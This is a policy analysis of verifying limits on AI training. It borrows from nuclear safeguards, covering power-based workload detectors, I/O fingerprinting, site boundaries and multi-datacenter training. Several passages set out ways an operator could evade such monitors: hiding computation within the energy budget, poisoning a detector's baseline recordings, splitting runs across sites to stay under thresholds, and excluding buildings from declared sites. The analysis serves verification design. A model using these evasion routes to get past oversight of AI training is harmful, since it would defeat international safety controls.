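Power use is a weak measure of how much computing took place. Using measurements from an A100, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. The energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. Even among 16-bit operations it varied twofold, partly because some numbers take less energy to multiply. A cheating operator could do the declared work in the way that uses the least energy and put the energy saved toward hidden work, and total energy use would still look normal.

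In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared format, because the hidden work uses the faster 8-bit format. This upper bound assumes that the operator gets every advantage at once. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues designed to match the energy of honest work could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The upper bound fell to 0.059 when they gave inspectors extra powers, including the right to rerun the declared work under the same conditions. Applied to the 30-day ceiling above, 0.059 is still about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Extrapolating from one A100 to a large cluster of newer chips is very rough, but the bound would have to fall another 15-fold to reach the limit of 10²⁴.

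The pattern of a chip's electricity use reveals much more about what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current a GPU drew and trained software to distinguish between training, inference and work unrelated to AI. The software was right 97% of the time on families of models it had not seen. Its detection rate for some kinds of disguised training was only 48% to 88%, though an additional test raised this to at least 98%. A similar classifier by Rahman and Tajdari, which relied on readings from the chip itself, fell from 98% to 43% against one disguise.

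Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried an approach closer to nuclear accounting. Kimpson recorded what permitted work looked like and had software flag everything else, rather than teaching it to recognise forbidden work. The test used one H200, a successor to the H100, with a probe clamped to its power cable. Kimpson hid 188 training sessions, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The software caught all of them, usually within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

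These are impressive results for a method developed without any examples of cheating. However, the test covered one chip and a very small model, and the disguises were not designed to beat this detector. The chip was also idle for most of the permitted activity, which included less than half an hour of inference. If the false alarm rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need a way to combine signals from many chips before anyone investigated.

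The recording of permitted work is the method's weakest point. Kimpson set the alarm level using 340 five-second recordings. Adding just 18 recordings of training, a minute and a half in total, made the software miss every instance of the hidden training that is hardest to detect, in which training and inference ran side by side on the same chip. The software still caught ordinary training and raised no extra alarms, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. An inspector would therefore have to watch the recording being made and make sure that the operator was not training anything at the time.

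The software can detect that a chip is doing something the operator did not declare, but it raises the same alarm for secret training as for an ordinary physics simulation that somebody forgot to list. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself show that the state has broken the agreement.

Sensors could also monitor a whole data center at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that detects the regular rhythm of a large training run in the building's electricity use, even when the operator has mixed the run with inference. Their tests so far use simulated data, and many small jobs would be harder to detect than one dominant run.

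### Copies leave no gap

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have no material balance. If a thief takes a kilogram of plutonium, the store holds a kilogram less, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original file in place, so stocktaking would find nothing missing. The same is true of training data and the model's output.

Copying a model is also very quick. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues mention two-terabyte drives that cost about $90 and can write 7 gigabytes a second. Such a drive could store a copy in 20 seconds and hold 14 copies. This is a large part of why Baker and colleagues would account for chips. They consider electricity a poor alternative because it has so many other uses.

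Inspectors could still record what crosses the boundary of a data center, much as they measure material entering and leaving a material balance area. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose attaching devices to every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. For each piece of traffic, the device would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and demand the matching data, which would go to a secure facility. Equipment there would check that the declared work could have produced the data, without showing it to the inspectors.

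Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device is meant to keep the results of forbidden work from leaving the cluster, but it would not stop an operator from doing that work inside. The data center would also need guards at the doors, because the device could not stop someone from carrying out a drive. A hidden model could stay in the data center and do useful work, such as writing code that left in ordinary-looking answers. Inspectors would have to catch that when they reran samples of the declared work.

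*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, argues more broadly against relying on totals. The number of operations a cluster performed, or the share of them that went into training, shows little about whether an operator used an approved model for a banned purpose. Cankaya therefore proposes recording evidence of every piece of work and auditing random samples afterwards. A state would have to avoid detection every time to keep its cheating secret.

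But inspectors would need to know what a mismatch meant, since a faulty chip, a software bug or a deliberate trick could each produce one. Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like, and agree on how to investigate mismatches. The working paper leaves open how much hidden computing an agreement could tolerate, a threshold for which plutonium safeguards use the significant quantity.

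### Does compute resemble nuclear material?

One strong objection to the comparison is that the same computing power can serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same GPU cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and detecting a substance would not be enough. Cankaya and colleagues likewise consider computing power far more dual-use than fissile material.

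Sarin is an unusually easy case, though, since most uranium under safeguards is in civilian use too. But the enrichment level of a uranium sample gives nuclear inspectors some evidence of its possible uses. A chip undergoes no comparable change when its owner switches from a medical model to a cyberweapon.

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues, defends the comparison in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He argues that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. Enrichment and reprocessing plants would be a fairer match for chip factories than nuclear powers are, and they also exist in only a small number of countries. Brundage is still right that nearly every advanced AI chip passes through a few known buildings, which are a very good place to start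 accounting for them.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Brundage's argument is about chips and where they are, and the evidence on smuggling suggests that the difficulties there come more from weak records than from anything special about computing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues are concerned with what the chips do, and for that centrifuges are a better comparison than uranium. Like computing capacity, enrichment capacity is a rate, and any capacity the operator doesn't use is lost. Inspectors have to visit the centrifuge halls as well as check the uranium account. But highly enriched uranium leaves traces on surfaces and has to be stored somewhere, which gives nuclear inspectors an advantage that AI inspectors would lack.

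Brundage also accepts that some things would be very hard to verify. Inspectors could probably follow the ten largest data centers, but following the largest thousand would be much harder, as would finding out whether a company had quietly switched off a safety feature. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to give other governments time to react by keeping the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, but Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds.

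The largest clusters could pass 10²⁴ operations within hours, but monthly accounts would reveal such a training run weeks later, if at all. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want to rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with inspectors visiting when the data look unusual. They also expect inspectors to be hard to recruit, because international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

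## What is a site, and who draws its boundary?

A site is an area that includes a nuclear facility and the buildings that support it. The Additional Protocol introduced the concept in 1997 and lets inspectors ask to enter any building on a site. Under the 1972 agreement, inspectors who went to a plant because something looked wrong could usually enter none of the surrounding area, because routine inspections covered only agreed strategic points inside declared facilities. The state draws the site's boundary itself, though the Protocol limits its choices.

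### The buildings next door at Tuwaitha

Iraq had three declared facilities at the Al Tuwaitha nuclear research center near Baghdad: two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they found that scientists had used other buildings all over Tuwaitha for a secret weapons programme. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), the scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into the compounds that enrichment needs, and built and run machines that enrich uranium in a magnetic field. They had also worked on neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. Some of this work took place right next to buildings that the IAEA was inspecting.

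The agency could in theory have asked for a special inspection, which can go beyond the strategic points. But governments had come to see special inspections as confrontational, and the Director General needed a compelling case for the Board before requesting one.

The United States gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures near North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. The structures looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste, and samples of the waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium the country had separated. When the agency asked for access, North Korea replied that the structures were military, and it refused entry even after the Board demanded a special inspection in 1993. South Africa was far more cooperative. One clue to its former weapons programme was an abandoned critical facility just outside the security fence of the Pelindaba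 nuclear site.

A declared nuclear site is a convenient place for a secret project because it already has trained staff, specialised equipment and waste treatment. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) give this as the reason for requiring information about whole sites. But this reason covers only part of what inspectors found in Iraq, where the larger secret plants were scattered around the country, far from any declared facility.

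### What belongs on a site

Article 18.b of the Protocol defines a site as the area that the state "delimited" in its design information for a facility, or in the simpler information it gives for a location outside facilities (LOF). The site must also include all installations co-located with the facility "for the provision or use of essential services". Several facilities can share one site.

The article's examples of these installations include hot cells, which are heavily shielded chambers where staff handle radioactive material by remote control. Hot cells count even if they process only irradiated material that contains no uranium, thorium or plutonium, presumably because the same equipment could handle spent fuel. Installations that treat, store or dispose of waste also count, as do buildings associated with the manufacture of certain listed items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes and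 very pure graphite for reactors. A centrifuge workshop beside an enrichment plant therefore belongs to the plant's site, although the workshop is not itself a facility.

The words "or use" matter because a hidden laboratory that provides no services to the declared plant still uses one if it sends its waste to the plant's treatment building.

A site lasts as long as its facility does, so a closed reactor keeps its site until it is decommissioned for safeguards purposes. A closed-down location outside facilities (LOF) keeps its site only if it had hot cells or was used for work related to conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing.

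The Protocol defines neither "co-located" nor "essential services". The IAEA gives advice on both in non-binding guidelines, which nearly all the states that had submitted declarations before 2004 had followed. It advises states to include cooling towers, water treatment, mechanical workshops, general stores and electrical substations when they are co-located with the facility. States can leave a substation or sewage works farther away off the declaration. A training center or a building that provides "computing services" belongs to the site if the service is essential, even if it stands just outside what people would normally think of as the site.

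The agency also advises that ownership should not affect whether a building is on a site. Otherwise a state could remove a workshop from inspectors' reach by selling it to a private company.

### Every building, and a map

Under Article 2.a.(iii), the state must give the agency a general description of each building on each site, including its use and, if they aren't obvious from its use, its contents. It must also supply a map of each site. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, and the state must report any changes by 15 May each year.

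The IAEA advises that an entry give the number of floors and the approximate floor area, or the building's dimensions. Describing past uses can also help, especially if they involved nuclear material. The map should mark the exact boundary and show every building, road, railway and river. The agency would also like coordinates for at least one point, so that its analysts can match the map to satellite images.

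The guidelines include a sample declaration for a research center in the invented country of Ruritania. It has 26 entries: three main facility buildings, 19 other buildings and four security gates. Most entries are a line or two long. They include a cafeteria of 1,100 square metres, a visitor center, and a three-storey building for "physics and life sciences support". One building contains a centrifuge workshop, and another organisation rents about a third of the floor space. The only change Ruritania reports for the site in the following year's update is that this share has risen to half.

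Even the entries for ordinary buildings are useful, because inspectors can compare them with what they see. If a building listed as a cafeteria had a tall ventilation stack and no kitchen, that would need explaining. Without the list, inspectors might walk past the building, not knowing what it was supposed to be.

### Universities, hospitals and split sites

The boundary is obvious for most plants. When the IAEA's staff proposed site declarations in 1996, they said the boundary would normally follow the perimeter fence, or run close to the security barrier if there was one. The boundary is less obvious at a university, which has no such fence around its nuclear work.

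Suppose a chemistry department has a laboratory that normally works with a few hundred grams of plutonium, which makes it an LOF. The IAEA advises that a site should not normally be smaller than one building, so the site would include the whole chemistry building, even the lecture rooms. It would also include a store for the laboratory's waste behind the building and a hot cell next door, but not the library or the law school.

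An old building may be harder to classify. If physicists worked with uranium there in the 1970s and it now houses the biology department, the IAEA would not treat it as part of the site. It would still like the state to describe the building, in an attachment or another agreed way. Inspectors who later found traces of uranium there would have a likely explanation.

Hospitals can become LOFs by accident, because some radiation therapy machines are shielded with depleted uranium. The site could then be a single room. The agency would prefer the state to ask to exempt the uranium from safeguards, since a place that holds only exempted material is not an LOF and has no site.

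A site can also consist of two or more separate areas. This may be because the plant has changed over the years or an installation providing an essential service is some distance away. The agency recommends that the state explain any split, particularly if the boundary differs from one it supplied earlier.

### Places just outside the boundary

Under Article 2.b.(ii), the agency can pick a place outside a site and ask the state what happens there and who is doing it. It only needs to consider that the place "might be functionally related" to the site's activities. The state must make every reasonable effort to answer.

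The IAEA's guidelines include a sample reply in which Ruritania answers the agency's questions about several places, all of which stay outside its sites. A machine tool factory and two warehouses where the state railway keeps heavy casks for rail transport are 2.4 km south of the research center. A works that makes steel vessels for the chemical industry is 7.8 km from a power reactor. Elsewhere, the guidelines list storage for shielded casks among the services that belong on a site when they are co-located, so 2.4 km is apparently too far to count as co-located.

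The state's reply does not change the boundary, even if it confirms the agency's suspicion, but the state can change it in its next yearly update. If the reply leaves questions open, the agency can ask to visit.

This clause looks like the one governments would have fought hardest, since it reaches private firms that may have no connection with the nuclear industry. They had plenty of chances to object during the negotiations. The Board set up a committee in June 1996 to negotiate the Protocol, and 61 states attended its first meetings that July, according to the IAEA. The committee worked from a nearly complete draft by the agency's secretariat and finished in April 1997. The Board approved the text in May.

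Governments hardly resisted the clause. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the same history, found that only Argentina and Egypt tried to limit it, by making the duty subject to a state's constitution. The committee adopted neither proposal, and the wording changed little between the secretariat's draft and the final text. One likely reason is that the draft already required only "every reasonable effort". Mexico objected that the same phrase, in a related clause on private research, was imprecise and might create loopholes. The chairman kept it, on the understanding that it meant a very serious effort.

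### The argument over private property

Governments argued much more about their constitutions in general. Belgium and Germany wanted the duty to provide information to be subject to national law. The secretariat replied that a state could then use its own laws to nullify the Protocol. Germany also wanted access to take account of constitutional limits on searches and seizures. Spain argued that places under state control should have stricter rules than private ones.

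The committee settled this by treating sites differently from other places. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the committee considered and rejected any constitutional exception for places with nuclear material, and the duty to give access to a site has no such exception. If the government lacks the power to open a private laboratory or workshop outside a site, the state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way, without delay. A state that leaves a building outside its site boundary therefore gains a possible excuse for keeping inspectors out.

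| | A building on the site | A private workshop near the site |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Size, use and, if unclear, contents, with yearly updates | What happens there and who does it, if the agency asks |
| Why the agency may enter | To check that nothing undeclared is there | To resolve a question or an inconsistency |
| Minimum notice | Two hours during a visit to the site, otherwise 24 hours | 24 hours |
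| If the state cannot give access | No exception | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |

The agency is not allowed to use its access to check declarations systematically, so its inspectors pick a few buildings rather than working through the whole list.

### Two hours' notice

The secretariat's early drafts required no notice when inspectors already at a site wanted to see another building there. Japan, Belgium, Germany and Egypt proposed at least 24 hours' notice in every case. Algeria later suggested 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria at least 48. Some of these periods would have given states more warning than they had under the 1972 agreement, which lets the agency make some of its routine inspections unannounced.

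Some of the worry was practical, because many buildings on a site contain no nuclear material and the officials who escort inspectors may not have the keys or the right to enter them. The secretariat agreed that some notice was reasonable for an adjacent building that nobody used regularly, but argued that an inspector who asked what was behind a door in a control room should not have to wait a day for the answer. It also had evidence from field trials that quick access was possible. Inspectors already at a location had reached other places on the site within 15 minutes in 34 cases out of 35. The states that took part were presumably willing, though, so the trials did not show that an unwilling government would grant such access.

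The committee based its compromise on a German proposal. The two-hour rule applies when inspectors are already visiting the site for an inspection or to check design information, and the agency can give even less notice in "exceptional circumstances". Japan gave "hot pursuit" as an example, and the secretariat wanted the term to cover cases where an inspector simply saw something puzzling and asked to look. The Protocol doesn't define the term, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the agency alone decides what qualifies. The agency must give notice in writing, stating its reasons and what the inspectors plan to do.

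Two hours is enough time to lock away documents or wheel out a small machine, but not to have cleared the buildings at Tuwaitha.

### Keeping secrets during a visit

Inspectors may come from countries that would like to know how a centrifuge works, and a company may not want outsiders to see its production methods. Article 7 therefore lets a state ask for managed access, in which it limits what inspectors can see, for example by covering equipment with sheets.

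The state can request this to withhold information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The committee considered other grounds that are not in the final text. Germany wanted to include "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then put that label on anything it liked. Australia suggested national security but later withdrew its support for the term because it was open to different interpretations.

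The state decides which information is commercially sensitive, but the agency decides what it needs to do to be credibly sure that nothing undeclared is there. If covering a machine would prevent the agency from being sure, the state has to offer an alternative. Greece wanted the text to state explicitly that the agency was the judge of what it needed, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because everybody understood it that way. The Greek wording would have been safer, since a government in a dispute years later may not share that understanding.

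The Protocol also does not explain how the two sides can agree on arrangements when inspectors give only two hours' notice. So that arrangements can be agreed in advance, the IAEA encourages states to mark sensitive buildings in their site declarations and, if the need is permanent, to propose arrangements as soon as possible. In the sample declaration, Ruritania marks its security building and parts of the centrifuge workshop. South Africa objected during the negotiations that a state could not keep such information up to date for every location, and marking buildings in advance remained optional.

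### Leaving a building off the map

The secretariat's 1996 draft defined a site as the area that the state drew "and as agreed by the Agency". The final Article 18.b omits the quoted phrase. The agency can question a boundary, and Article 2.c requires the state to clarify its declaration on request, but the agency cannot redraw the boundary.

Suppose a state wants to hide a workshop inside a fenced nuclear compound. If it lists the workshop as a storeroom, inspectors could ask to see it at two hours' notice. If it leaves the workshop out, the boundary has to bend around it, and satellite images will show a building that is missing from the list. The IAEA can also compare the boundary with the one on the plans that the state submitted with its design information, often years earlier. It recommends that a state explain any boundary that looks "idiosyncratic", for instance because it seems to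 exclude a particular building.

The sample map excludes three buildings that were inside the original boundary of Ruritania's research center. Scientists once studied low-grade uranium ore there, but the work stopped and the government sold the buildings to private companies, which now do bioengineering and solid-state physics. The companies describe their work as highly proprietary, though they are willing to meet the agency. The agency offers this as an example of a reasonable exclusion, and it probably is one, but a cheating government could give the same explanation. Since ownership is irrelevant, the test is whether the buildings still provide or use services essential to the site's nuclear work. Inspectors could hardly determine that without going inside, and once the buildings are excluded from the site, inspectors need a question to resolve and must give a day's notice before they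 can enter.

How much the state gains depends on what it is hiding. Work with uranium or plutonium leaves particles that are hard to clean up in a day. Inspectors first used wiped samples and analysed individual particles in Iraq, where this proved a powerful way to detect undeclared work. In North Korea, samples showed that the Yongbyon plant had separated plutonium on several occasions, although the government had admitted to only one. A workshop that assembles centrifuges and has never handled uranium leaves no such particles, so an extra 22 hours would help its owners much more.

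The Protocol would have made Tuwaitha much harder to hide. Iraq would have had to list every building on the site or draw a boundary with holes around the ones it wanted to keep secret. At Pelindaba, a boundary along the fence would have left the abandoned critical facility outside, and the agency would have had to notice the building and ask about it. The waste stores at Yongbyon would have belonged on the site if they were close enough to count as co-located, since Article 18.b gives waste storage as an example. North Korea's claim that they were military would not have justified refusing access, because the Protocol has no exception for military buildings on a site.

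None of this binds a state that stays out of the Protocol, and North Korea has never had one in force.

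## Could a site be drawn around a cluster spread over several buildings?

The site definition would work for an AI cluster in one building or on one fenced campus, but not for one spread over a city or a country. The state would declare the buildings at each place, but inspectors would not learn from those declarations that two places were training the same model.

Whether a site can cover the whole cluster matters even if the state declares every building. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and two data centers in different cities each do 6 × 10²³ operations of one run. Inspectors at either data center would find work below the limit, although the whole run exceeds it by a fifth. If the agreement also had a high reporting threshold, some of the chips might not have to be declared. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s, which a developer could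 divide among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. With a threshold of 10,000 H100s, none of the 20 would count as a facility.

No AI agreement has sites yet, so the table below applies the nuclear rule to a declared cluster instead of a nuclear facility. Inspectors could get access to anything marked "outside" only as a functionally related place, so they would have to ask questions first and give a day's notice of any visit.

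| | One building | One campus | One metropolitan area | Distant campuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other halls with AI chips | On the site | On the site | On their own sites, if declared | On their own sites, if declared |
| Cooling | On the site | On the site | With the hall it cools | With the hall it cools |
| Power plant or substation | On the site if close by | On the site if close by | Sometimes outside | With each campus if close by |
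| Stored data and saved models | Sometimes outside | Usually on the site | Sometimes at another campus | Sometimes at another campus |
| Network rooms | On the site | On the site | With each building | With each campus |
| Cables between buildings | None | On the site | Outside | Outside |

### One building

According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* (2026), xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into its first large data center, Colossus. Epoch AI measures Colossus's main buildings at 0.07 square kilometres and the whole site at 0.39, so most of the site lies outside those buildings. A boundary along the fence would include the cooling equipment and any substation on the grounds, in line with the IAEA's advice to nuclear states.

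Nuclear inspectors want to see such buildings because someone could hide nuclear work in them. At a data center, the power and cooling equipment is also evidence of how many chips could be running. Epoch AI used this evidence in June 2026 to study Colossus 2, xAI's larger data center in the same city. A company filing suggested that the servers there had at least 830 megawatts of power. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900. An operator who hid a hall full of chips would have to hide its cooling and electricity too. Declarations under an AI agreement should therefore state the capacity of this equipment, whereas nuclear site declarations state only what each building is for.

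Some things a cluster needs may be far away. Engineers often start jobs from an office in another city, and the training data may be stored in another company's cloud. Both are essential to the run, but they are not co-located with the cluster. Inspectors lose little by leaving out the office, because its laptops can't train a large model. Leaving out remote storage matters more, because the storage may hold saved copies of a half-trained model, which the operator could use to continue the run in a different building.

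A site should normally cover at least a whole building, so a site drawn around a cluster on one floor of a rented data center would also include the other tenants' space. If a bank had a server room on the next floor, the state would have to describe it, and inspectors could ask to look inside. Managed access could protect the bank's data.

### One campus

OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene has about 0.36 square kilometres of main buildings on 3.5 square kilometres of land. A fence would work well as the site boundary here, because it stays in place whatever the operator does to the network. If Oracle, which owns the data center, split the halls into eight separate clusters and rejoined them the same day, the site would not change. None of the American definitions based on network speed has this advantage.

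A boundary drawn on land can still have unexplained gaps. Meta is building a campus called Hyperion in Louisiana that is about 8 km long and 1.6 km wide. It covers 11 square kilometres, with a piece cut out of its western edge. The land in the gap may belong to somebody else, but a state could draw the same boundary to leave out a hall it did not want to declare. Under the Additional Protocol, the state would have to explain the gap if the agency asked.

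The nuclear timetable of one update each May would be too slow for these campuses. On 15 June 2026, the roof of a third building at Colossus 2 was already half finished. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the campus had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August and should have 1.8 million early in 2027. The additional 700,000 could arrive between two yearly updates. An AI agreement would need to require an update before chips go into a new hall.

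A shared campus raises the problem of unrelated tenants on a much larger scale. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center owners, expects planned gigawatt campuses to let several tenants share substations, high-bandwidth fibre, and renewable power generation and storage. Read literally, the Protocol's phrase "provision or use of essential services" could put every company on such a campus on the site of one tenant's cluster, because they all use the substation. The word "use" causes less trouble in nuclear law, where it helps to catch hidden laboratories and few innocent neighbours share a plant's waste treatment.

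An AI agreement could avoid this by listing the services that count. Sharing a fast internal network or a store of model files would make another tenant's building part of the site, because either would let computers in both buildings work on the same model. Sharing electricity would not, though the substation would still be on the list.

### One metropolitan area

Epoch AI's database lists the two Colossus data centers in Memphis as separate entries and now gives their owner as SpaceXAI. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval. Data Center Frontier describes a planned 2-gigawatt campus in Mississippi that would cost $20 billion.

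The state border would not matter to an international agreement, since the United States would declare both sides of it. But the turbines' placement shows that a company can have ordinary commercial reasons for putting an essential service somewhere else. Whether the turbines belong on the Colossus 2 site would depend on how close they must be to count as "co-located". In the IAEA's sample declaration, 2.4 km was apparently too far, so a power plant at that distance would probably be outside the site.

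Distance is a poor guide to which buildings belong together. Google has groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that both groups handle AI and ordinary cloud work, and quotes an estimate that the Columbus campuses have more than a gigawatt of capacity, about half of it for AI. A Meta data center is across the street from one of the Columbus campuses, while the far ends of Hyperion, which belongs to one company, are 8 km apart. A rule that included everything within a kilometre would put Meta's data center on Google's site and split Hyperion.

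A state could draw one site with several separate areas around all of Google's Columbus campuses, since nuclear sites can already have more than one area. It would have to describe every building, including the half of the capacity used for cloud work, and inspectors could ask to see any building at short notice during a visit. States would have little reason to volunteer for this, because the definition would also allow them to declare each campus as its own site, which would be less burdensome.

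The cables between the campuses would then belong to no site. If inspectors at one campus noticed a thick bundle of new fibre leaving the building, they could ask where it goes, but they would need to give 24 hours' notice to visit the other end. The operator could stop a shared training job within minutes, long before the inspectors arrived.

### Distant campuses

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated network connected its new Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 km apart, so that they could train models together. The Atlanta site has 636 megawatts of computing power and is the fourth largest in Epoch AI's ranking. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers by fibre.

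Google had already trained its first Gemini model across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that one Gemini run used 12 to 19 "superpods" of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Google has not disclosed how many data centers they were in. The chips in each superpod split a copy of the model between them. The superpods trained on different data and combined their results after each step, a method called data parallelism. It suits distant sites because separate copies of the model need to exchange data only once per step, while chips that share a copy exchange data constantly.

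The link speed needed depends on the size of the model and how often the sites combine results. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one set of updates is 2 terabytes. If two sites exchange it once a minute, they need about 267 gigabits a second in each direction. That is above the 25 Gbit/s threshold in MIRI's draft treaty but below the 300 Gbit/s threshold in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, so the sites would count as one cluster under the first definition but not the second. Developers can let each site train alone for many steps before merging the results. If the sites merged every 100 minutes, they would need only 2.7 Gbit/s, which is below both thresholds.

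The best published test comes from NVIDIA, which sells the equipment. It trained a model with 340 billion weights using Oracle data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The chips ran at 49% of their theoretical speed, compared with 51% at a single site, so the distance reduced performance by about 4%. Dozens of sites may not do as well as two, but this loss is so small that a government that wanted to hide a run might accept a much larger one.

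Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a far bigger case, a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites beside existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 km of fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. Each site would draw about 435 megawatts on average. Satellites could find data centers of that size, and their power plants would be next door. An ordinary site boundary would therefore work for each one, but the boundaries would not show that all 23 were working on the same training run.

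Training over the public internet is much less advanced. Epoch AI reviewed these projects and found that even the largest had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as Grok 4. That is far below what an agreement limited to frontier training would cover. But it is about 5 × 10²³ operations, half of the 10²⁴ at which MIRI would ban a run and 50 times the level at which it would require approval. Under a treaty that strict, inspectors would already have to worry about groups that train without dedicated cables.

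There is also evidence that companies need to spread training across sites less than people once expected. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that limits on power, permits and construction time were pushing single-site training to a breaking point. Since then, the largest single sites have kept growing, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled about every ten months, so training at one site remains practical for now. But a government hiding a banned run would have a reason to spread it out that ordinary companies lack, and the equipment is already on sale. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) advises customers that, once training outgrows one data center, the network has to "stop being a site boundary".

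A legal site covering Wisconsin and Atlanta would make little sense. The two-hour rule for buildings on a nuclear site depends on inspectors being able to reach them on foot or by car, and inspectors in Wisconsin could not reach Atlanta in two hours. The cable between them would also pass through equipment huts, typically every 80 to 100 km, where amplifiers strengthen the signal. Somebody could connect a third data center at one of these huts, but under the nuclear rule each hut would be at most a functionally related place.

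Drawing a site around a cluster would be even harder if its linked campuses were in different countries. Each state declares what is on its own territory, so neither state's declaration would describe the whole cluster.

### One declaration for linked places

One solution is to leave the sites as they are and add a declaration that lists the places able to work together. The IAEA has the power to combine material balance areas at distinct sites. An AI agency could similarly combine linked data centers into one computing account and check the total against the training limit. This would solve the problem in the example of two cities with 6 × 10²³ operations each.

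However, the agency should not copy the nuclear rule that transfers inside a combined area go unreported. For AI, inspectors most need to know about the connections between buildings, so the declaration should give each link's two ends, its capacity, the company that runs it and the date it entered service. If two countries share a cluster, each could declare its own end, and the agency could check that the entries match.

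A company can change which data centers work together by changing a software setting, so a declaration of those working together today could be out of date tomorrow. Declaring every data center that could exchange data would mean listing all the data centers a cloud company owns. Google's are all connected to each other in some way, and so are Microsoft's.

Declaring the equipment would be better. A new cable takes months to lay, and the optical equipment at each end takes time to buy and install. An agreement could require states to report any link above a set capacity, say 1 Gbit/s for every 1,000 H100-equivalents at the smaller end, before it carries traffic. For two sites with 50,000 H100s each, the threshold would be 50 Gbit/s. The capacity would have to include unused fibre that an operator could switch on within days, and companies often lay far more fibre than they need. The 2.7 Gbit/s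 link in the earlier example would still not have to be reported, but a lower threshold would cover a very large number of ordinary connections.

A declaration like this is useful even if it is incomplete, because an unlisted high-capacity link would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to prove what had passed through it. Without a declaration, an operator whose two data centers were found to be sharing a job could say that nobody had asked about links between them.

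### The chemical treaty's plant site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a plant site in its verification annex as the "local integration of one or more plants" under one operational control, including common infrastructure such as offices, repair shops, utilities, laboratories and warehouses. For many ordinary organic chemicals, a plant site must be declared if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year in total, so a company can't avoid declaring it by dividing production among several workshops on the same land.

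Defining a site by who controls it would handle several of the cases above more sensibly than defining it by distance. Meta's data center would not be on Google's site, because Google does not run it. The gas turbines in Mississippi would be on the same site as Colossus 2 if the same company ran both and the turbines were close enough to count as local. A tenant who only shared a substation would not be part of the site. The rule of adding up production across the whole plant site would also work for chips, and it would stop an operator from avoiding a threshold by keeping 16 H100s in each of ten buildings on one campus.

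The definition's weakness is that control over computing is often divided. At Colossus 2, the chips belong to SpaceXAI, and the users are SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor. Anthropic also uses Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, hundreds of kilometres away. If control belongs to the company that runs the building, a customer could split one training run between buildings run by two companies, and they would still count as separate sites. If it belongs to the company that decides what the chips compute, one building could contain three plant sites, and their borders would move whenever a customer rented more chips.

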